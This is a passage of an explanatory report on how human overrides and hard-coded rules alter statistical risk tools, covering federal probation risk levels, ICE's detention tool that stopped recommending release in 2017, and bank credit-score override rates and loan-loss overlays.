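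In all six groups, the rate of new arrests is much closer to that of the group they left than to that of the group they joined. For the three groups that moved to high, the difference from the group they left is at most 0.2 percentage points. In total, about 519 of the 5,409 people moved up had a new arrest, compared with about 505 expected from the rates of the groups they left and about 1,409 from the rates of the groups they joined.

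The overrides also lowered the share of people at the high level who had a new arrest, from 32% to about 22%, because half the people at that level were now there through an override. If everyone moved up had received the average number of contacts for their original level, officers would have made roughly 6,700 fewer contacts a month. By comparison, they made about 10,800 a month with, or about, the people whose points put them at high.

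### What the larger study adds

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years each. Officers had overridden the risk levels of 10.6% of them, again almost always upward. The table gives the AUC for the overridden people only, first using their original levels and then their adjusted ones.

| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
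|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Discretionary overrides look more common than in 2016 at least partly because this study kept the officers' labels. Officers gave a reason that belonged in the policy category for more than a third of the overrides they labeled discretionary.

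The AUC of 0.51 for sex offenses shows that the rule discarded the differences within the group, but not that the group as a whole was at the wrong level. If a rule puts everyone in a group at the same level, the AUC within that group is exactly 0.5, because nobody ranks above anybody else. Officers had put 93% of this group at high, so the AUC would have been close to 0.5 even if all of them had belonged there.

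Of the people with a sex-offense override, 13.6% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. A group with a below-average arrest rate was therefore getting the most intensive supervision. The override also discarded large differences within the group. The arrest rate was 6.5% for people whose points had put them at low risk and 25.0% for those at moderate risk.

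An AUC for the whole population avoids the problem, because it also depends on whether the overridden people rank correctly against everyone else. The counts and arrest rates in the 2016 study give an AUC of about 0.70 for the original levels and about 0.67 for the adjusted ones, a noticeable loss given that officers changed fewer than one in ten levels.

Cohen and colleagues also report that overridden people had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest than matched people without overrides. The comparison is between people at the same final risk level, and those who reached the high level through an override usually had fewer points than those who reached it without one, so the lower odds do not mean that officers had picked out unusually safe people.

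The rare downward overrides may have been better. In the 2020 data, 9.7% of the 175 people whom officers moved down to low had a new arrest. Most of them came from low/moderate, but their rate was closer to the 7.0% among overridden people who started at low than to the 18.7% among those who started at low/moderate. Perhaps officers lower a level only when they have a strong reason, but 175 people are too few to be confident.

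### Ontario and other places

The same pattern appears outside the PCRA. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory in Ontario. According to the summary by Cohen and colleagues, the sample had 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Staff overrode the risk level for 35.1% of the first group and 15.1% of the second. They raised the level for 14.9% of the whole sample and lowered it for 1.6%. The adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones.

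*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found much the same among 40,539 people assessed with Ontario's version of the tool. Staff had overridden 15.4% of the risk levels, 94.1% of those upward, and the adjusted levels generally predicted worse. Developers of such tools have suggested keeping overrides below 10% of assessments, much as lenders monitor how often staff depart from a credit score. But a low rate does not guarantee good overrides, since the federal rate in 2016 was within that limit.

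Erring on the side of caution does not fully explain the drop in predictive accuracy. In a Canadian study of 3,646 people by Guay and Parent, which Cohen and colleagues also summarize, 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and the AUC among overridden people still fell. However, McCafferty's study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found a decline too small to be statistically significant.

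*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers had analyzed overridden people separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. This comparison also covers only overridden people, so part of the drop may come from rules that put nearly all of them at the same risk level.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Staff of the office that developed the PCRA wrote the 2016 federal study, and Wormith received royalties from the inventory. Independent replications would therefore be useful, although the arrest rates in the 2016 study are simple counts that leave little room for interpretation.

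### Could closer supervision have prevented the arrests?

Perhaps the people moved to high were dangerous, and officers kept them from being arrested again. Officers did supervise them more closely, averaging 3.1 contacts a month for people moved from low to high, compared with 1.1 for those who stayed at low. These contacts include conversations with employers, relatives and others who know the person.

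Cohen and colleagues reply that 15.0% of overridden people had a new arrest whether one sorts them by original or adjusted level. This does not answer the objection, because both figures count the same people and the same arrests and would be equal no matter how many crimes supervision had prevented.

The 2016 contact figures suggest that closer supervision does not explain the low arrest rate among people moved up from low to high. People whose points put them at high averaged about the same number of contacts, 3.3 a month, but 32.0% of them had a new arrest, compared with 4.2% of those moved up from low. If the two groups had been equally risky, similar supervision should have left them with similar rates. It would also be a strange coincidence if supervision had reduced the rate of each group moved to high to almost exactly the rate of people who stayed in its original category.

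The objection could still be partly right. Without the extra supervision, the people moved from low to high might have had a rate of 6% rather than 4.2%. This is most plausible for sex offenses, because 81% of the people moved up from low under that policy received treatment through the probation office's contracts, compared with 49% of those whose points put them at high. Closer supervision may also catch more violations and send people back to prison, where they cannot commit new crimes in the community.

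Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* that the federal policy of lighter supervision for low-risk people had not compromised community safety. That suggests extra contacts prevent few arrests in this group. To measure the effect of extra contacts properly, the courts would have to leave a random selection of the people covered by the policy at their original supervision level.

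### Rare and severe harm

Defenders of the sex-offense rule can also argue that it is meant to prevent rare, grave crimes, which hardly show up in a count of all arrests. The 2016 study also allows a test that counts only arrests for violence, which include homicide, kidnapping, rape, sexual assault, robbery and assault. The arrest rate for violence was 0.6% both for people moved from low to high and for those who stayed at low. It was 2.7% for people moved from low/moderate to high, compared with 2.2% for those who stayed at low/moderate. It was 8.7% for people whose points put them at high.

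These figures are less decisive than the ones for all arrests. The 0.6% rate among the 1,272 people moved from low to high is about 8 people. If their true rate were 50% higher, we would expect only about 4 more, a difference that could easily be missed because of chance variation. Many sexual assaults never lead to an arrest, and neither federal study reports sexual reoffending separately. Someone convicted of a sex offense may well be more likely to commit a later one than someone with the same points and a different record. In that case the rule could be justified even though it fails the test on general arrests.

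The severity of the crime does not by itself justify the rule. If a small probability of a grave crime warrants intensive supervision, it does so for everyone with that probability, whatever their past offense. Defenders need to show that people convicted of sex offenses commit such crimes more often than others at the same risk level. The closest evidence in the override literature is a 2016 study of Canadian youth by Schmidt and colleagues, which measured sexual reoffending and found that overrides made the risk levels worse at predicting it. However, the study included only 204 young people with sex offenses, and staff had raised the level of 74% of them, so it also has the problem that the group is concentrated in fewer levels.

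The federal rule was also supposed to be temporary. Officers were to start people convicted of sex offenses at the high supervision level, assess them thoroughly and then lower the level for those who did not belong there. Both federal studies cover first assessments, so they do not show how often officers later lowered the level. The courts now require officers to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level to anyone in this group. In 2017 the courts also added a measure of violence to the PCRA's supervision levels, which addresses part of the concern about severe harm within the assessment itself. Both changes came too late for the published data to show their effect.

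Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. They warn that officers who could not override a level might change the answers on the assessment until it produced the level they wanted. The resulting score would look like the model's own, and an evaluator would have no original level to compare it with.

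## Immigration detention: a risk tool that could no longer recommend release

The federal probation policy gave most people with a sex offense the same risk level, but other people's levels still depended mainly on their points. In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) went further, changing the software that advises its officers on detention so that it could not recommend release for any combination of scores.

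Immigration detention is civil, so its legal purpose is to prevent danger and flight, not to punish. Congress requires detention for some groups, including people with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE must decide case by case whether the person is dangerous or likely to miss later proceedings. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) reports that an ICE study recommended a risk assessment tool in 2009. By the end of January 2013, ICE was using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationwide.

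### Two scores and a grid

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring rules from more than 1,700 pages they sued to obtain. An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The software checks whether the law requires detention, then calculates two scores.

The public safety score adds points for criminal charges and convictions, violent warrants, escapes and suspected gang membership. In the first version, 0 to 4 points meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. The flight score adds points for signs that someone might disappear and subtracts points for ties to the community. A total of −5 or less meant low risk, −4 to 1 medium and 2 or more high.

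In an invented example, a man crossed the border unlawfully in 2005 and has no criminal record. His public safety score is 0. His flight score drops by one point for living with close family, one for six months at the same address, one for valid identification and two for a child who is a US citizen. His total of −5 is just low enough to qualify as low risk, and without the identification he would be medium risk.

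A grid turns the two levels into a recommendation. It covers people who have no special vulnerability and whom the law allows ICE to decide whether to detain. "Bond" in the table means that the person is detained but can be released by paying a sum as a guarantee that they will return.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | From 2012 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release |
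| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Detain |
| High | Any | Bond | Detain |

The scores are the raw output and the recommendation is the final output. A supervisor reviews every recommendation and can depart from it (a discretionary override), but must give a written reason. When the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor, there is no recommendation to override, so the supervisor doesn't have to give a written reason.

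Release was always a rare recommendation. About a month after the national launch, the tool recommended it for 0.8% of people, including those whose detention was mandatory. It recommended detention without bond for 47% and bond for 33%, and left the decision to supervisors for 20%. Supervisors released 10%.

### Fitting the tool to its supervisors

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. In January 2014, ICE changed the scoring to match decisions that supervisors were already making, and told field offices to expect fewer overrides. For example, drug possession went from low to moderate severity, and the upper limit for low public safety risk fell from 4 points to 3. A single recent conviction for possession, worth 4 points, now made someone a medium risk. ICE could instead have checked what happened to the people it released to see whether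 the tool or the supervisors had judged them better.

Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and the later changes, but received none. They found no sign that ICE had ever adjusted the tool using data on whether people actually fled or committed crimes. Because ICE had adjusted the scores to match its supervisors' past decisions, later agreement between scores and supervisors partly reflected supervisors continuing to decide as they had before.

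In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. It also dropped many of the flight factors and gave 14 points to anyone who had entered unlawfully after January 1, 2014, a group the administration had made a priority for deportation. Community ties could subtract at most six points, so the tool could not rate anyone in this group a low flight risk. It would still have recommended releasing the man who arrived in 2005.

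### June 2017

The next change removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. ICE announced the change in a message telling field offices that "all recommendations provided by RCA will now be compliant" with President Trump's executive orders on immigration enforcement. The message is quoted in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), a brief by lawyers for detained immigrants.

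Reuters reported the change in June 2018. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, gave much the same explanation in a statement published by Defense One (2018), saying it had removed "release" to align ICE's processes with an executive order. An ICE spokesman added that staff could override the tool, according to the Reuters passage quoted in a records request by the journalist Singer-Vine (2018). Neither explanation included a claim that the release recommendations had been wrong, so by the government's own account the rule carried out a policy rather than correcting a model error.

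ICE appears to have changed the scoring at the same time. According to Belsher and colleagues, the 14 points for recent unlawful entry now applied to everyone who had entered without inspection or whose entry date was unknown. The man who arrived in 2005 went from 0 to 14 points for his entry. Even if ICE had kept the release recommendation, he would no longer have qualified for it.

### What remains of the model

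If a tool recommends detention for every input, its recommendation carries no information about the score. Suppose 30% of the people ICE arrests are low risk. Then 30% of the people with a "detain" recommendation are also low risk, and a supervisor learns nothing about a person's risk from reading it. Replacing the model with a better one, or with a roll of the dice, would not change any recommendation.

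The RCA came close to this limit. Detention was the only definite recommendation it could make, but it could still refer a case to a supervisor. Under the 2015 grid, referred cases had lower scores than those marked "detain", so a referral still suggested lower risk. It is unclear what replaced "release" for the lowest-risk people. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, believe it was either a referral or a bond recommendation, though their New York data contain no bond recommendations after February 2015.

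Because ICE still computed the scores, a supervisor who didn't know about the rule could mistake the recommendation for the result of the assessment. An officer conducted an interview, the software weighed the person's history, and the word "detain" appeared beside two risk levels. In November 2020 an ICE official testified that the New York office still took the recommendation into account. Nobody has measured how much it affected decisions, and supervisors had started detaining more low-risk people before the change.

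The change had a more definite effect on paperwork. Before, a supervisor who wanted to detain someone with two low scores had to explain why. Afterward, the supervisor could detain that person without having to justify a departure from the tool. If the tool now recommended "detain", the supervisor had to explain a decision to release.

### Agreement with a constant recommendation

According to Koulish and Evans, ICE has said it judges the tool by how often officers override it. In New York, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February 2017. By May the share was almost 40%, as the new administration told officers to pursue immigration violations regardless of risk. In June, ICE removed the release recommendation and the share quickly dropped. The tool had improved by ICE's measure, but only because it no longer produced the recommendations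 that supervisors had been rejecting.

An invented example shows why the measure fails. ICE arrests 1,000 people, and 300 of them have low scores. One version of the tool recommends release for those 300 and detention for the other 700, while a second recommends detention for everyone. The table shows how often supervisors agree with each version.

| What supervisors do | Agreement with the tool that uses the scores | Agreement with the tool that always recommends detention |
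|---|---|---|
| Follow the scores exactly | 100% | 70% |
| Detain 180 of the 300 and 680 of the 700 | 80% | 86% |
| Detain everyone | 70% | 100% |

Agreement with the second tool is the share of people whom supervisors detain. The calculation doesn't use the scores, so the figure would be the same if the scores were perfect predictions or random numbers. Worse, supervisors who follow the scores exactly appear to disagree with the tool most often, while those who ignore them completely seem to agree every time.

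Supervisors' agreement with the first tool doesn't prove that the tool was accurate either, since both can be wrong in the same way. But the level of agreement at least depends on whether supervisors treat people with different scores differently.

### The lawsuit in New York

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office, sued ICE in *Velesaca v. Decker* over what they called its "No-Release Policy". The complaint said that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterward, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

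The underlying counts appear in Judge Hellerstein's ruling, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). They come from an analysis of ICE's records by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and cover people whom the tool rated low risk for both flight and danger.

| | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 874 | 322 |
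| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Either | 409 (47%) | 12 (4%) |

The 47% figure includes bonds, but the 3% figure does not. The fall is from 47% to 4% with bonds included in both figures, or from 40% to 3% with bonds excluded, so it is almost as large as the complaint said.

The new tool did not cause all of the increase. The earlier period combines years with very different practices. Koulish and Evans found that ICE detained 35% to 40% of low-risk people without bond in 2013 and 2014, but about two-thirds after the 2015 changes. Detentions rose again in early 2017, while the tool could still recommend release. The new enforcement policy probably drove both the supervisors' decisions and the change to the software. The low-risk group also changed, because ICE had made a low flight score harder to get than it had been just before. This makes the later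 figure more striking.

ICE released or offered bond to 12 of 322 low-risk people, so it could learn almost nothing about whether such people flee or commit crimes. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem. Some evidence may still exist, because detained people can later ask an immigration judge for bond, which the plaintiffs said judges grant in about 40% of hearings. If ICE kept the scores along with the recommendations, researchers could compare them with the later conduct of people released on bond.

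ICE denied having a no-release policy. It said officers considered each person individually and that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a conviction or pending charge. It also cited a nationwide rise in missed hearings. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown any sharp change in these factors around 2017, and that arrests of people with no criminal background had increased. Criminal records also do not explain the table well, because it covers only people whom ICE's own tool had rated low risk.

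ICE also argued that its staff had increasingly departed from the tool's recommendations, which might suggest independent judgment. But after June 2017, departing from "detain" meant granting release or bond, and the New York office did that only 113 times by September 2019, across all risk levels. Most of the additional departures presumably came from the spring of 2017, when supervisors were detaining people the tool recommended releasing.

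Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. ICE had denied having such a policy but had not argued that one would be lawful. In March 2020 the judge barred the New York office from applying release practices "more stringent or more onerous" than those it used before June 6, 2017. The order did not cover people who had already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge, and it did not mention the tool.

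### After the order

By mid-April 2020 the New York office had added a worksheet for recording its reasons. In May ICE asked Hellerstein to replace the order's wording with a ban on denying release without individual decisions, and he refused. The ICE official testified that the office was still using the altered tool in November 2020. In December the plaintiffs asked the court to make the office return to the earlier version, and the two sides entered settlement talks in 2021.

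The plaintiffs and ICE reached a settlement in 2022 that required individual custody decisions. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers accused ICE of breaking it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarizes their motion, which alleged that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so if the figures are right, the practice did not depend on the administration that removed the release recommendation.

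ICE was still assigning risk classifications in 2025. That August, it moved a man from a federal jail in Brooklyn to a county jail north of the city, saying that an assault charge had raised his classification and that the higher classification required the move. ICE did not explain how it arrived at the classification. The RCA was built to recommend whether to detain people and at what security level, so a score can still affect where ICE holds someone even when it no longer affects whether ICE releases them.

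## Bank credit scores: override rates as a warning sign

ICE judged its risk tool by how often officers overrode it, and that rate fell once the tool stopped making the recommendations that supervisors rejected. US bank regulators have long tracked a similar rate for credit scores, but they defined it more carefully and treated a high rate as a reason to examine the model. Banks can also check whether the score or the override was right more easily than ICE could, because they eventually learn whether the people they lend to repay.

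### The scorecard and its cut-off

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for various facts and adds them up. Its developers choose the points by studying past borrowers, whom the bank has classified as "good" or "bad" accounts depending on how they repaid. Unlike in the bail and probation tools, a higher score means a lower risk. The bank approves applicants who score above a cut-off and declines those who score below it. According to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), each bank sets the cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to take.

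In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan at a bank whose cut-off is 200. She gets 70 points for having missed no payments in two years, 55 for using little of her existing credit, 45 for six years with the same employer and 25 for her housing situation. Her total is 195, so the bank would decline her if it followed the scorecard. The score is the raw output, and the cut-off turns it into a decision, much as the matrix does in San Francisco. The final output is the answer the bank gives her.

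That answer can differ from the scorecard's for several reasons. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sorted overrides into three categories:

- A policy override applies a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of applications.
- An informational override relies on facts that the scorecard lacks, such as large deposits at the bank.
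- An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling".

If the loan officer approves the woman because she has $40,000 in savings at the bank, the override is informational. If the officer approves her because she seems trustworthy, it is intuitive. Both are discretionary overrides. A policy override follows a rule, such as declining everyone who went bankrupt in the past two years, whatever their score. It is hard-coded if the software applies the rule automatically.

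The OCC told banks to count the overrides in each category and to measure how the resulting loans performed. If approvals based on savings turned out well and approvals based on gut feeling turned out badly, a bank that combined the categories might see the loans perform just as the scorecard predicted and miss both findings.

### Two rates instead of one

The OCC recommended two rates. The high-side override rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cut-off who are declined, and the low-side override rate is the share of those scoring below it who are approved. The override rates in the bail and probation studies are instead shares of all cases.

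| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 60 declined | 20 approved | 80 |
| Override rate | 10% (high-side) | 5% (low-side) | 8% |

Separate override rates for applicants above and below the cut-off prevent a misleading comparison over time. Suppose only 400 of the next 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off. Staff still decline 10% of those 400 and approve 5% of the other 600, for a total of 70 overrides. The overall rate falls from 8% to 7%, although staff are no more willing to follow the scorecard than before.

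The bank can also test its generous overrides much more easily than its strict ones. It will learn whether the 20 people approved below the cut-off repay, and it can compare their record with what their scores predicted. Because of selective labels, it will not learn this about the 60 people it declined unless it can find out how they repaid other lenders.

Lenders have looked for a simple limit on override rates. BankersOnline, a trade website, told one lender that examiners were rumored to check for possible discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but that no such figure appeared in the examination procedures. The OCC wrote that a reasonable rate depends on the product, how the bank uses the model, and whether the bank is still moving from human judgment to automated decisions. It accepted that overrides might rise temporarily during this transition, while staff learned to trust the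 new system, but it wanted banks to phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective.

The concern about discrimination is sound because overrides let a bank treat applicants with the same score differently. If a bank decides by score alone, giving different answers to applicants with different scores is not in itself unequal treatment. The OCC said its examiners might compare applicants approved through overrides with declined applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores. A low override rate does not rule out discrimination. A bank could override only 5% of the scores below its cut-off and still give all of those approvals to White applicants while declining Black applicants with the same scores and savings.

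### The missing middle band

Some banks replace the single cut-off with a band and escalate applicants who score within it to an analyst. In the OCC's example, the band runs from 190 to 210. Banks with such a band commonly counted an override only if they declined someone who scored above the band or approved someone who scored below it, and left everyone in between out of the analysis.

Suppose the 600 people in the example scored above 210 and the 400 scored below 190. Another 250 people scored in the band from 190 to 210, and the analyst approved 150 of them. If the bank leaves this band out of its override analysis, it still reports a high-side rate of 10% and a low-side rate of 5%. The OCC called leaving out the band inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off for override analysis. With a cut-off of 210, 650 people scored at or below it and the bank approved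 170 of them, so the low-side rate is 26% instead of 5%.

The omission matters because the scorecard is least useful in these cases. Applicants with 195 and 205 points have almost the same predicted risk, and a small scoring error could put either of them on the wrong side of a 200-point cut-off. Someone with 300 points would be on the wrong side only if the score were off by 100. The OCC wanted banks to study the middle cases because they show how well the scorecard works for marginal applicants. A bank that excludes them tests the scorecard mostly on easy cases.

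A bank can also lower its reported override rates by widening the band. Suppose it extends the band to 230, and the extra 20 points cover 120 of the 600 high scorers, including 30 of the 60 it declined. The high-side rate then falls from 60 out of 600 (10%) to 30 out of 480 (about 6%), even if every applicant gets the same answer as before. ICE's tool had the same loophole, because a case it left to the supervisor could not count as an override.

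The OCC's method also has a drawback, which is that it counts all 150 of the analyst's approvals as overrides, though the bank had asked the analyst to decide and the scorecard had arguably not produced a decision. A rate of 26% might alarm a manager even when the system is working as planned. The bank could avoid this by reporting the band on a separate line, as long as it also reports how the loans approved within the band perform.

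### What a high rate can mean

In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on models in banking, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. The regulators treat these overrides as a sign that the model has limits or is not performing as intended in some respect. They say the model often needs revision or redevelopment if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve results.

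When overrides made for the same reason consistently improve on the scorecard's predictions, that is strong evidence that the scorecard is missing something. Suppose a bank approves 500 people below the cut-off over several years because they have large savings. The scorecard predicts 50 bad accounts among them, but there are only 20. Savings probably contain information that the scorecard lacks, so the bank should try adding them to it. Loan officers may also have picked the most promising savers for other reasons. The bank could check this by testing whether savings predict repayment among borrowers who needed no override.

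A high override rate is much weaker evidence, because it measures how often people disagreed with the model, not who was right. Federal probation officers raised thousands of risk levels, but later arrests matched the original levels much better. Rebuilding the assessment to agree with the officers would probably have made it worse.

A bank can count overrides on the day it makes them, but an applicant's creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent, according to the OCC. A sudden rise in the override rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a bank should consider at least three other explanations before it rebuilds the model.

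A high override rate may be the fault of a bad rule, not a bad scorecard. Suppose a bank automatically declines all self-employed applicants, and 60 of its 600 high scorers are self-employed. The high-side override rate is 10% however good the scorecard is, because the rule ignores the score. If self-employed people repay as well as their scores predict, the bank should drop the rule and keep the scorecard. The 2011 guidance doesn't quite address this case, because it describes overrides as model users exercising expert judgment.

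An override rate may rise because the bank's policy has changed. A bank that stops financing boats will start declining boat buyers with excellent scores, and its override rate will jump even though the scorecard hasn't changed. Overrides of ICE's tool in New York rose for a similar reason in early 2017, after officers received new enforcement instructions. The OCC recommended that banks keep a dated record of events that affect lending, but many did not. With such a record, an analyst could match a jump in overrides to a change in policy.

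The applicants may have changed. If a bank starts advertising to recent graduates, more applicants will have short credit histories and low scores, and staff may approve many of them because they have good job offers. That would raise the low-side override rate. The scorecard may then need work because the bank is using it on people unlike those it was built for. The OCC accepted such use as a temporary second-best approach in a new market, provided the bank checked early on how well the scorecard suited the new applicants.

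A change in applicants can also make a sound scorecard look bad. The OCC described banks that sent out credit offers and lost far more than they had projected, even though borrowers in each score range performed almost exactly as predicted. People with weaker scores had accepted the offers more often than expected. Suppose a bank expects half its new borrowers to come from a range where it loses 4% and half from a range where it loses 1%, so it projects an average loss of 2.5%. If 80% come from the weaker range, it loses 3.4%. Managers who respond by declining more high scorers would raise the override rate, even though the predicted loss rate for each range was correct.

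### Problems that a low rate can hide

A low override rate can be just as misleading. In an OCC example, a scorecard originally had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, so about 1.6% were bad. Conditions then worsened, and the ratio fell to 30 to 1, or about 3.2% bad. If the ratio halves at every score, the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly and its AUC stays about the same, but it predicts only about half the actual share of bad accounts. Loan officers looking at one application at a time may notice nothing and override no more scores than before.

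The bank might not need a new model in this case, because it could raise the cut-off to the score where the ratio is again 60 to 1. The OCC called adjusting the cut-off the easiest response, while developing and validating a new model might take 12 to 24 months. Redevelopment makes more sense if the ratio also rises less steeply with the score than before, because the scorecard is then becoming worse at separating good applicants from bad ones.

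The people who make overrides may also have an interest in the result. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge a model's output when it benefits them. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan has a reason to dispute a refusal but little reason to dispute an approval, and so might catch many of the scorecard's mistakes below the cut-off and almost none above it. The low rate of high-side overrides would then reflect the commission more than the quality of the scorecard.

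### When caution replaces improvement

A bank can also adjust all of a model's outputs at once, for instance by adding a margin to every predicted loss, instead of overriding single cases. In their 2011 guidance, regulators accepted such conservative adjustments as useful, "though not an excuse to avoid improving models". They warned that a bank might see the adjustment as a solution and stop trying to improve the model. They also noted that a cautious assumption may not stay cautious over time, and that users may start to discount outputs that are too conservative.

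In a hypothetical example, a bank has two groups of loans of equal size. Its model predicts that 2% of each group will default, but the true rates are 1% and 5%. The average true rate is 3%, so the bank adds one percentage point to every prediction.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Model's prediction | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Prediction after the adjustment | 3% | 3% | 3% |

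The adjusted total is correct, but the predictions for the two groups are still wrong by an average of 2 percentage points, and the prediction for Group A is worse than before. An evaluator who checks only the adjusted total would see perfect average calibration and no reason to rebuild a model that can't distinguish a group with a 1% default rate from one with a 5% rate.

The regulators recommended testing both the original and the adjusted forecasts against actual outcomes, which they called "parallel outcomes analysis". In the example, this test would reveal the problem if the bank ran it on each group separately. The bank can run the test only if it keeps the raw output. Researchers applied the same kind of test to federal probation.

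### Adjustments to loan-loss models in Europe

The largest public body of evidence on such adjustments comes from European banks. The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks to set money aside for expected losses before borrowers default. Banks estimate these losses with models and then often add an "overlay", an adjustment made after the model has run. An overlay set by a fixed formula resembles a hard-coded override, while one chosen by a committee resembles a discretionary override.

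The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), a report on 51 banks it supervises, found that overlays made up roughly a quarter of provisions for loans that borrowers were still repaying. That share had not visibly declined since the pandemic, although many people had expected banks to need fewer overlays as they gathered more data.

By the logic of the 2011 guidance, a persistent adjustment of this size would suggest that the models need rebuilding. The ECB disagrees, at least for new kinds of risk such as disrupted energy supplies, geopolitical conflict and climate change, which most banks have too little historical data to model reliably. For these risks, the ECB prefers an overlay with a sound method to forcing them into a model, which would reduce the model's quality, and it considers ignoring them the worst option. This is a good objection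 to treating every large or lasting adjustment as a sign of neglect, because rebuilding a model helps only if the bank has enough data to do it.

But a third of the banks lacked a proper process for handling information and relied too heavily on subjective judgment. Some banks used a single overlay for many risks, and some considered new risks only through their effect on the economy as a whole. The ECB points out that a trade war might bankrupt companies that depend on exports even if national output stays the same. A bank that adjusts all its loans by the same amount would then set aside too much for some borrowers and too little for others, as in the example above.

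Another common flaw was adjusting the total without changing the rest of the calculation. Under IFRS 9, a bank generally sets aside the losses it expects from the next 12 months, but it must cover losses over the whole life of a loan once the risk of default has risen significantly. Suppose a group of loans is expected to lose €1 million over the next year and €4 million over the loans' lifetime. A bank worried about energy prices might add a 20% overlay and set aside €1.2 million. But if the risk of default has risen significantly, the bank should have set aside at least €4 million. Only 49% of the banks let their adjustments affect which loans they treated as riskier, up from 43% in the previous review.

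The ECB also compared provisions with profits before provisions at the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits had larger overlays relative to their loan books, and the relationship was statistically significant. The model-generated amounts showed no such relationship. The ECB concluded that overlays were a potential tool for managing earnings, that is, for setting aside more when profits are high to make results look steadier.

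The comparison does not prove that any bank used overlays to smooth its earnings. It compares different banks on a single date, and banks that make riskier loans may both earn more interest and need larger overlays. But if risk were the whole explanation, model-based provisions should probably have been higher at more profitable banks too. Profitable banks may be especially exposed to the new risks that their models miss, but that would need separate evidence. Following the same banks over several years would help, because a bank that smooths its earnings should reduce its overlays when its profits fall.

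Later figures suggest that banks' reliance on overlays may be declining. In *Financial reporting of European banks* (2025), a survey of 26 banks in 12 countries, the consultancy Forvis Mazars found that the weight of overlays in loan-loss provisions continued to fall through the end of 2024. Its data run a year later than the ECB's. The samples differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

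### What the rules require now

On April 17, 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin, including the appendix that defined the two override rates. The new text, which the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, does not contain the word "override" or the earlier warning about conservative adjustments.

The new text is shorter and more general, so the omission does not mean that the regulators now consider override rates useless. The text still advises banks to compare model outputs with real outcomes, and the FDIC's credit card manual still lists a section on overrides. But a bank can now stop counting overrides without departing from the main guidance, and the regulators say they will not criticize banks merely for failing to comply with that guidance.

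The new definition of "model" matters more for hard-coded overrides because it excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It clearly covers a scorecard and excludes a rule against lending to anyone under 18. A rule against lending to people who recently went bankrupt is harder to classify, because a bank could defend it with an economic theory or present it as plain policy. The guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applications and simple fixed rules to correct its answers, both the model and the rules could fall outside the guidance.

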